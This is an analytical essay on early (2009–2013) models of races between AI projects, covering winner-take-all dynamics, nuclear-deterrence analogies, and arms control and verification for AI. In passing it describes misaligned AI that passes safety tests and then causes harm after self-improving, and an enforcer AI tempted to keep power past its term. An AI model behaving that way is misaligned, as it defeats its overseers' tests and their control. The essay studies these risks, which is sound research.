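# Early models of races between AI projects and winner-take-all development, 2009 to 2013

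## The question these writers asked, and the ideas they started from

Between 2009 and 2013 a handful of researchers in California and Oxford wrote about races to build the first very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They had in mind a machine that could do the work of AI researchers, and so could design its own successors. They asked whether, if several companies or governments were all within a year or two of building one, the first to succeed would win everything and leave the others with little or nothing. They also asked how much care the teams would take along the way if they believed this.

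Testing a system takes time, so a team that does it may lose the race to a team that doesn't. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) called this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. An accident with such a system would threaten everybody, while the benefits of coming first would go to the winner. They also expected the powers that were most optimistic or cavalier about the risk to be the most likely to take the lead.

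### Who wrote, and where

Most of the discussion is in six works. The earliest is Carl Shulman's paper for the 2009 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. Shulman (2009) asked how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to the regulation of AI. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For the same conference in 2010, he and Anders Sandberg wrote about a world that already has plenty of computing power and lacks only the right software. Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed.

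Shulman's 2011 text with Stuart Armstrong, who gave his affiliation as the drug-discovery company InhibOx, is an extended abstract on the blog of a planned book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. They said the full paper would present a game-theoretic model in which the risk of catastrophe depended on the number of competitors, how much luck affected development times, how much faster a team could work by taking risks, and how much each team wanted to be the first to build safe AI. Springer published the book in 2012. It contains "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a survey chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, and a chapter by the economist James Miller on the incentives of companies.

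In 2013, MIRI and FHI each followed with a technical report numbered 2013-1. MIRI's report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), is about how much an AI could gain by working on itself. FHI's report, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is an eight-page mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety.

The six works came from a small circle of seven people, and Shulman contributed to four of them. MIRI noted that he contributed to the Oxford report while he was a research fellow in California. Sandberg, his 2010 co-author, appears in that report's acknowledgments. Shulman and Miller had also each written guest posts for the online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, in which Hanson disputed much of what the Singularity Institute believed about sudden leads.

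Most of the work was written for conferences or published in-house. An exception is the Springer chapter, which Muehlhauser, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, described as under peer review. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) later published the race model in the journal *AI and Society* as *Racing to the precipice*, and added a caution to the abstract about whether the results would persist in more realistic models.

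This does not make the arguments wrong, but it makes agreement among these works much weaker evidence than agreement among six papers by strangers. The writers also take premises from one another. Armstrong and his co-authors, for example, start their model from the claims that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that it may be dangerous. They cite Yudkowsky and others for both claims instead of arguing for them.

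### The ideas they started from

The oldest of the borrowed ideas is the intelligence explosion, which comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with average human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He estimated that it would be worth perhaps a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.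 He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky remarked that many people have since questioned this. The argument's weak point is that a machine able to design a slightly better machine does not set off an explosion if each further improvement is much harder than the last. Good also described only one line of machines, each designing the next, with no rivals. The writers of 2009 to 2013 kept the line of self-improving machines but added a competitor a few months behind.

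Such a race might end in what Bostrom (2005) called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?*, which a philosophy journal printed in 2006, defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton can be good or bad. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that stays in the background and only guarantees security. Bostrom allowed that a singleton could also form without a victor, either because all advanced cultures come to share the same values or because a moral code spreads that rewards those who follow it.

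He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he saw a case for wanting one. A world with one agency at the top can stop dangerous arms races, which a world of many independent powers may be unable to do. But everything then depends on that one agency. A state that ruins its economy falls behind its neighbours, loses people to them and may copy what they do better, whereas a bad singleton would have no neighbours to lose people to or learn from. A singleton is one of the few things that could reliably prevent an AI race, but the winner of such a race might also set one up.

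A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which a single project could do that. Bostrom defined the term slightly after the works it helps to explain, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He had earlier written of a "decisive lead", and Shulman and Armstrong of a "decisive advantage", without saying exactly how large it had to be. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because a would-be ruler has to survive the others' response.

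Historical cases are hard to interpret. In the comments on an online reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one reader offered the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology twice defeated millions. Others objected that imported disease was a major cause of the defeats and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI could find human allies too. That seems a partly fair answer, but it implies that superior technology was not enough by itself and that the politics of the losing side also mattered.

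Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI built to have, and to keep, goals that are good for humans. Good had asked for a docile machine, but Yudkowsky asked for the right goals because a machine that obeys only while it is weak is no use once it is strong. Shulman and Armstrong, drawing on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and better defences, so a system with the wrong goals could behave well enough to pass safety tests and then cause great harm after it had improved itself.

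The idea also complicates who counts as the winner. In a footnote, Yudkowsky held that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, which may in turn depend on whether its programmers had solved the Friendly AI problem. If a team finishes first with an unfriendly AI, the AI wins rather than the team.

The last borrowed tool comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams, A and B, each of which can work carefully or hastily. If both work the same way, each has an even chance of finishing first. A hasty team always beats a careful one, but an AI built in haste has a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster, while a careful one is safe. Each team values its own success at 1, and counts a disaster or the rival's success as 0. Multiplying the chance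 of finishing first by the chance of a safe result gives what each team can expect:

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0, B 0.75 |
| **A is hasty** | A 0.75, B 0 | A 0.375, B 0.375 |

If both teams are careful, either can raise its expected value from 0.5 to 0.75 by rushing, so this is not an equilibrium. If both rush, a team that slows down alone falls from 0.375 to 0, so neither will. Both teams rushing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if both were careful, and it exposes the rest of the world to a one-in-four chance of disaster.

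The result depends on how much each team minds losing. If each team values its rival's safe success at 0.8 instead of 0, it can expect 0.9 when both are careful and only 0.75 if it rushes alone, so both being careful becomes an equilibrium. Both rushing remains an equilibrium too, since a team that slows down alone drops from 0.675 to 0.6. Goodwill makes the safe outcome possible in this example but does not guarantee it, because each team still has to expect the other to be careful.

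Real teams are unlikely to calculate the equilibrium, but Armstrong and colleagues suggested that they could drift to it, with each team gradually trimming its precautions as the others trimmed theirs. Their abstract calls the level at which this stops the "correct" amount of safety, meaning only that no team can do better for itself by changing its precautions alone. The chance of disaster at that point may still be very high.

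### Three questions inside "winner-take-all"

Shulman and Armstrong headed the core of their abstract "An AI arms race may be 'winner-take-all'." Muehlhauser and Salamon allowed for the same possibility in 2012, in a passage on the incentives to move first, and the whole discussion starts from it. "May" is a fair hedge, but the phrase combines three questions: who finishes first, how much power that brings, and whether the power lasts. The writers often move from one question to the next within a paragraph, though a person could accept the winner-take-all view on any one of them and doubt it on the others.

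The 2013 race model works out only who finishes first, which depends on skill, money, luck and willingness to cut corners. The model fixes the value of a successful AI to the team that builds it, and the game ends when the AI exists, so the mathematics doesn't show that the prize is large or that anyone keeps it.

For a lead in time to give a project power, it must first become a lead in capability, which an intelligence explosion could bring about. Suppose one project is six months ahead. At the ordinary pace of research, that might put it one product generation ahead. If its AI systems make progress twenty times faster, it makes ten years of ordinary progress in those six months, and the rival stays far behind until its own systems take off. Shulman and Armstrong had this in mind when they claimed that a short lead could achieve what the American nuclear monopoly did not. Forethought's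 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same reasoning, warning that AI systems that improve themselves would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and so make a winner-take-all dynamic more likely.

The leading project must then turn its lead in capability into power over other people, who own nearly everything and have armies. One estimate in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs, unless the jump came so fast that nobody was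 prepared. Another commenter thought the requirement to outcompete the whole world was too strong, because a project that controlled the right small part of the economy, such as the major armies, would not need to outproduce the rest. This argument was about what would happen after the race, and neither side disputed that somebody would come first.

Whether the power lasts depends on other facts. Bostrom thought that a leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton might then be "perpetually stable". But he tied that stability to surveillance, mind control and other security technologies good enough to prevent challenges from within. An AI might invent these quickly, but they would still have to be invented, and the leader would have to want to use them. Shulman and Armstrong similarly thought that a national monopoly could have permanent consequences,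 possibly including permanent totalitarianism, if the state used it to make its position stable.

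## Shulman and Armstrong: a few months' lead compared with the nuclear monopoly

In their 2011 abstract, *Arms races and intelligence explosions*, Shulman and Armstrong did not expect drones or robot soldiers to decide an AI race between states. Armies were using far more automated weapons than before, but this had done little to upset the balance between the leading powers. A country with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter or resist an attack.

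They worried about the speed of invention. Suppose a government sets up an AI version of the Manhattan Project and has sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years. If it uses that time to start an intelligence explosion, a rival only a few months behind can fall many technological generations behind in weapons, sensors and defences. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap this wide might let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

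This seems to conflict with their view of drones. If old missiles can deter a country with better drones, they might also deter a country with better AI. Whether they would depends on how many generations ahead the leader is.

### Why one generation would not be enough

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to hit back after a first strike, which is called second-strike capability. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how an attacker might take that ability away. The attacker could destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever the victim fires back.

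A modest technical lead helps with all of these but doesn't complete any of them. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, this tracking was never good enough for the United States to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine may not be able to call the result a victory.

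The game model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for this decision. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

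If D is 100 and I is 1, a 50 percent chance of success requires a prize worth 102, which is more than the damage the attacker risks. At 90 percent the prize must be worth about 12, and at 99 percent only about 2. A lead of one generation might raise the chance of success from very low to 50 percent, but a sane government would still hold back. Shulman and Armstrong needed a lead that made success almost certain.

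Shulman and Armstrong wrote only that a gap of many generations is much more likely to make disarmament safe than any single generation is to give a decisive advantage over the one before. That can be true even if both are unlikely.

### The monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Shulman and Armstrong used the history of the atomic bomb to ask whether one government could get months or years ahead of others. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945 (the United States), 1949 (the Soviet Union), 1952 (Britain), 1960 (France) and 1964 (China). Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had been a formal partner in it, so without this help the Soviet and British tests would presumably have come later. This record makes a lead of some months easy to believe. However, it covers only five countries and one technology, and the dates also depend on when each government decided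 to build a bomb.

The harder question is how the leader used its lead. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Shulman and Armstrong dealt with this in half a sentence, writing that an AI leader could secure its monopoly with far fewer resources and far less loss of life than the United States would have needed to accept.

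The historical evidence partly bears them out. The atomic bomb of the 1940s was a lead of one generation, and it was not decisive. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes American war plans that fell far short of disarming the Soviet Union in a single strike. American planners believed that Soviet ground forces could overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. According to the report, the attacks were unlikely to break the public's will to fight and might strengthen it.

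But some American officials wanted to use the monopoly anyway. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised the government to rethink what counts as aggression, so that American forces could attack before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the President should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. A few months later Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who sat on the board, argued for a preventive nuclear war in a classified memo. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Both public calls came after the Soviet test of 1949 had ended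 the monopoly.

Preventive war never became policy. According to Gentile, this was because nobody could settle whether hostile speeches, or a Soviet bomb that Moscow had not used, would justify it, and because Americans held to the ideal of not throwing the first punch. President Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against taking the memoirs as a guide to military thinking at the time, since Truman read a later doctrine of deterrence back into years when the planners were mostly thinking about how to win. Truman's own reluctance is better documented. According to an extract on CrimeReads from a book about him, he often repeated that he had ordered the use of atomic weapons once and never wanted to do it again.

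The monopoly was not much use as a threat either. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in September 1945 that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov joked back to show the Americans that the threat did not impress him.

So there were two obstacles, the losses a war would bring and the unwillingness to start one. An AI lead might reduce the losses. Why a lead would make a president more willing is much less clear, unless a disarming attack would kill so few people that it no longer felt like the same decision.

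### The lead lasts only until the rival's own explosion

Shulman and Armstrong wrote that rivals may be many generations behind, but only "until their own intelligence explosions". If the leader is six months ahead and does nothing to its rivals, they start their own explosions six months later, and its superiority may last only a little longer than that. To keep its lead permanently, the leader must therefore act against its rivals while it is still ahead, by disarming them, sabotaging their projects or forcing them to submit.

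Within the window, the leader has to discover a way to disarm its rivals, build whatever that takes, trust it without a full trial, and then give the order. The United States didn't manage this in the four years of its nuclear monopoly. A lagging state can be safe again without catching up, as long as it keeps enough missiles out of reach. Some ways of doing that are cheap. Lalwani mentioned nets over roads and decoy vehicles, neither of which requires an AI as good as the leader's.

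It may also be hard for either side to tell when the window opens. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman, in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, points out that no such filter will exist for the first superintelligent system. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a country's rivals would notice sensors all over the ocean, but might not notice if AI suddenly let the country make much better use of intelligence it already collects. A secret lead gives the leader more time, but a rival may assume the worst if it cannot tell how far behind it is.

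Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed, even on incomplete information, that a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He thought the Cold War was a poor guide because the two sides had years to work out concepts such as mutual assured destruction, in which each can destroy the other whoever fires first, whereas with AI the situation might change within weeks or months.

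Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. The 2011 abstract describes that situation, but its laggards only wait for their own turn.

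### Could an AI lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Since 2025, several writers have examined how the leader in AI would actually disarm its rivals, a question Shulman and Armstrong treated only briefly. Most discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance might have a cyberweapon that can wreck a country's infrastructure, or far better drones, while its rivals' nuclear weapons still work. Goldstein and Salib, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), suggest that the leader in such a world could win proxy wars almost at will. A country that lost the race would no longer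 be able to project force around the globe, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for the stronger outcome. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI does the design and engineering work and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the defender has the advantage. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines, underwater drones to follow the ones they find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands.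 He adds that this is well within the range of wars that nations are willing to start, so his argument addresses Truman's reluctance as well as the cost.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about nine-tenths by the mid-2030s, but his own figures make that look optimistic. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two launch companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration together make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI made all of that free, it would still have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing and parts to reach nine-tenths. Pimpale thinks it could remove a good deal of that cost, since a $100,000 satellite part may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

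The larger difficulty is that a country needs a lead of years to launch thousands of satellites, and everyone can watch it doing so. Shulman and Armstrong had in mind a lead that might be only a few months.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani went through the same list of weapons for 80,000 Hours and thought that deterrence would probably survive. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and a defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater. Missile defences have to deal with decoys that cost less than interceptors. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and are hard to reach even if their location is known. A cyberattack could be possible much sooner than a satellite network, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani expected it mainly to delay a response, and nobody could test it on the real target. Even a country that has lost its leaders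 may retaliate. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system to retaliate.

AI can also help whoever is hiding. Rehman expects it to improve decoys and false signals as well as detection, and expects the advantage to shift back and forth, so a decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise. Rendall and colleagues cite a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

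These arguments are least reassuring if progress is very fast. Winter-Levy said that the critical question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt, and Lalwani agreed that a sudden takeoff could change their conclusion. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), governments usually take a very long time to modify strategic weapons. An accelerating rival could therefore find new weaknesses faster than they could fix the old ones. But fast technical progress doesn't remove every delay for the attacker. Its armed forces still have to learn to use the new systems, and somebody has to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a prediction that none will be fired in return.

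*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does not address this problem. Its model assumes the AGI race allows no credible second strike, because the first to get AGI dominates everyone else in every domain. But a country that already has missiles at sea keeps its second strike until the leader finds a way to remove it. On the present evidence, a few months' lead looks like enough for large advantages below the nuclear level, but disarming a nuclear rival would take either a much longer lead or an invention that nobody can yet describe.

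Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to consider giving more people the authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone keeps cancelling them. Both make an accidental launch more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that relying on AI for military decisions could raise the chance of a major war even if no state can disarm another. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States, for similar reasons, to put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race.

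### Danger before anyone uses the weapon

Shulman and Armstrong saw a second difference from the nuclear case. A bomb is dangerous mainly when someone uses it, while an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe during development.

The Manhattan Project had one scare of this kind, when its scientists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and they went ahead. The formal analysis, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, after the first explosions. It confirmed the earlier result, but Shulman and Armstrong remarked that it came too late to protect anyone if the answer had been different.

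Shulman and Armstrong concluded that, because the scientists thought the danger was tiny, the episode was weak evidence about whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious risk to all of humanity. No government had faced that choice, but one might in an AI race, since many of the scholars they cited put the risk of catastrophe well above negligible.

Having only a few months makes this worse. To get many generations ahead in that time, a state would give its AI systems enough computing power to run at superhuman speed or in very large numbers, and people could then no longer supervise the work in detail. The systems would also need to make decisions across a very wide range of situations, which would make their behaviour harder to predict, and slowing down to check them would use up the state's lead.

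Shulman and Armstrong gave AI accidents special moral weight because they could cause human extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered plague could probably rebuild, but an AI that killed billions would probably leave no survivors. The machines might carry on, but perhaps without individual identities, play, love or happiness. Citing the economist Bryan Caplan, Shulman and Armstrong also warned of permanent totalitarianism, which could arise without an accident if a state kept control of its AI and used its temporary lead against its rivals.

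## Could an agreement stop the race? Arms control for AI as seen from 2009

A government that expects to lose a winner-take-all race has a reason to want a treaty that prevents it. Governments have signed treaties on other weapons, and in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* Shulman asked how well the lessons of nuclear arms control apply to intelligent software.

The paper is about 1,800 words long. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists no co-author for it, but MIRI's publication list credits both Shulman and Armstrong, as do some later writers. Armstrong co-wrote the 2011 abstract on the same subject, which may explain the confusion.

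### Buying time, and the reply that rivals won't wait

Shulman began by considering software at least as capable as a skilled person, which programmers might design from scratch or make by copying a human brain. An intelligence explosion led by such software could leave people no time to think or to supervise it. Several writers had therefore called for regulation to slow the field and give researchers more time to make the machines safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, so a country that restricts research only gives the lead to one that doesn't. Some of them cited the failure of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

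Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy reasoned the same way. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a discussion with them. They agreed that the American military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

This is a good argument against regulating alone. It is weaker against an agreement among all the leading countries, because no rival would be left outside to take the lead. The nuclear comparison also depends on what counts as failure. Five countries had tested a bomb by 1964 and nine have nuclear weapons today, so the spread has been slow, though nobody stopped it. The people who wanted AI regulation were asking for time, and by that standard the nuclear record looks much better. It is harder to say how much of the delay the treaties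 caused, since many countries relied on a nuclear ally and may never have wanted a bomb of their own.

### More to gain, and more ways to cheat

Shulman and Armstrong thought states had much stronger reasons to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons. When one more country gets the bomb, its neighbours are worse off, but deterrence is fairly stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An AI capable of starting an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as someone built it, either through an accident or through the builder's military dominance. Even the leading state has something to gain from a treaty, because an accident in its own laboratory would kill its citizens too.

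The first obstacle is that AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Each small advance brings economic and humanitarian benefits that far outweigh its immediate drawbacks. A politician who wanted to restrict AI would have to give up these benefits to avoid a danger that is distant, unfamiliar and hard to predict. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks. They had more hope for an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety rules and shared the benefits among all the powers.

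Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but inspectors can tell civil from military uses by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI has no such line between civil and military programmes, and that this makes non-proliferation much harder. The same computers can train a system that designs medicines or one that designs weapons.

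The second obstacle is verification. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every country that signed. They called this "incredibly intrusive".

The third is enforcement. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear agreement after they find out, but a country that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion may soon be strong enough to ignore them. A small calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a cheating state gains G if it succeeds, that punishment costs it P, and that inspectors have a chance p of catching it before it finishes, in which case it gains nothing. A nuclear cheat that gets past the inspectors still pays the penalty once it tests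 its bomb, so it can expect

(1 − p)G − P.

An AI cheat that gets past them never pays, so it can expect

(1 − p)G − pP.

If G is 10, P is 8 and p is 30 percent, the nuclear cheat expects to lose 1 and the AI cheat expects to gain 4.6. To make AI cheating unprofitable, inspectors would have to catch more than G/(G + P) of all attempts in time, which is 56 percent here. A bigger prize gives every state more reason to want a treaty, but it also increases the incentive to cheat. If the prize is 100 instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch 93 percent of attempts.

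Fear of an accident reduces the temptation to cheat, since a government that cheats could be harmed by its own AI. If a government thinks there is a one-in-three chance of disaster, and counts a disaster as a loss as large as the prize, the prize of 100 is worth only about 33 to it and inspectors need to catch 81 percent of cheats. But a government that thinks the risk is tiny has no such reason to avoid cheating, and Shulman and Armstrong expected such optimists to be ahead in the race.

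The calculation probably makes nuclear arms control look more effective than it is. Years of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its bombs, so punishment after the fact can fail with nuclear weapons too. But other nuclear-armed countries can still deter a country that cheats. The writers feared that if someone cheated on an AI agreement, nobody would be able to deter the cheater afterward.

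### Ways out: watching, sharing and early AI systems

More surveillance would make an agreement easier to verify. Tomasik, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute, thought that private developers would find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improved, and he cited the 2009 paper on this point. He also drew on the nanotechnology debate, in which Mark Gubrud had argued in 1997 that nations would have to give up some sovereignty to allow intrusive inspections, and Jürgen Altmann had proposed inspectors who could go anywhere at any time. But a government able to watch every programmer and computer could also watch its political opponents. Shulman and Armstrong listed permanent totalitarianism among the dangers of a race, and a treaty that depended on total surveillance might reintroduce some of that danger.

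Sharing the benefits of AI would make cheating less attractive, because a state that could lose the race and still get most of what it wanted would have less reason to cut corners to win. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. A state that doubts this will want its own AI as insurance, and so will rejoin the race.

Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems might solve the enforcement problem. If these systems caused no catastrophe and gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could use them to impose safety rules on everyone and "go slow" on the later steps. This might work, but only after the most dangerous part of the race. Someone would first have to build the systems in a hurry, avoid a catastrophe, gain enough power to command the rest of the world, and then choose to use that power to enforce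 caution.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Shulman, Salamon considered another kind of early system, a software copy of a particular human brain. She thought that a world with such emulations would soon change, but that they might help people build safe AI. An emulation would at least begin with human motives, whereas programmers would have to specify a designed AI's motives from scratch.

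In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an enforcer on purpose. His "AI Nanny" would be only mildly more intelligent than people and would not rapidly improve itself. It would be connected to a worldwide surveillance system and would stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI, or using other technologies that could destroy humanity, until people understood the risks better. It would then hand over control. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, has a narrower version, in which the AI's only goal is to keep anything from seizing the world's computing resources until the Singularity Institute has worked out how to build a friendly one. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden intelligence explosion.)

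Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in their 2012 chapter that a nanny might be nearly as hard to build as Friendly AI. The nanny would have to recognise dangerous projects without also shutting down hospitals and weather forecasts. It would have to be powerful enough to defeat any AI built in secret, yet keep to its own limits and give up power when its term ends, even though staying in power would help it achieve almost any goal. A team that could guarantee all this would already have solved much of the Friendly AI problem.

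The nanny may still be somewhat easier to build, because a temporary guard doesn't need a complete account of what is good for people, and a machine that never redesigns itself has fewer chances to lose its original goals. If so, it might be worth building first. The political problem is more awkward. Unless one team imposes the nanny on everybody else, governments have to agree on who builds it and what it may forbid, and if they could agree on that, they could probably agree to a treaty.

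*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the proposals of this period into action by society, external constraints on AI systems, and AI systems whose internal design makes them safe. The AI nanny depends on all three, because society has to accept it, it constrains every other AI, and its own design has to be safe.

### Tomasik on governments and cooperation

Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states, but in 2013 companies and universities did most AI research. Tomasik thought this would change. He wrote that the militaries of powerful countries, unless they were very naive, would not let companies develop AI privately forever, and that at some point the American military would confiscate the project. He allowed for exceptions if AI took off before anyone realised what was happening, or if the developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that protected them.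 In 2026 companies still build the leading systems, so governments have been slower to step in than he expected.

He did not think government control would make the race safe. Governments might botch the work because they didn't see the risks, or use AI for totalitarian purposes, and hostility between countries would make both more likely. He still preferred a race between governments to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers who might be unable to coordinate. Governments that recognised the problem could also impose a moratorium on private work.

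Tomasik questioned one common argument against racing. Bostrom had pointed out that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they wouldn't share what they learned about making AI more powerful either, so secrecy would slow both safety research and the race itself. He could not tell which effect was larger.

He mostly proposed ordinary diplomacy, such as stronger international institutions, more trade, better treaties and better verification. He also hoped for less nationalism, and wrote that there would be no point in a race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which of their governments won. He admitted that world peace is not a neglected cause, and suspected that money would do more good in direct AI safety research like MIRI's. He thought work on cooperation was a reasonable second choice for donors who didn't want to fund MIRI.

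A friend of Tomasik's worried that talking about an AI race might start one, because governments that took the idea seriously would begin sooner and leave less time to prepare. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Tomasik took the worry seriously but thought the risk was small. Superhuman AI was already common in popular films, and governments cannot write rules for a technology they don't understand. He also thought that governments with decades to prepare would be more likely to negotiate, while those that learned of the danger late would panic. He called this a gut feeling, and there was little evidence either way.

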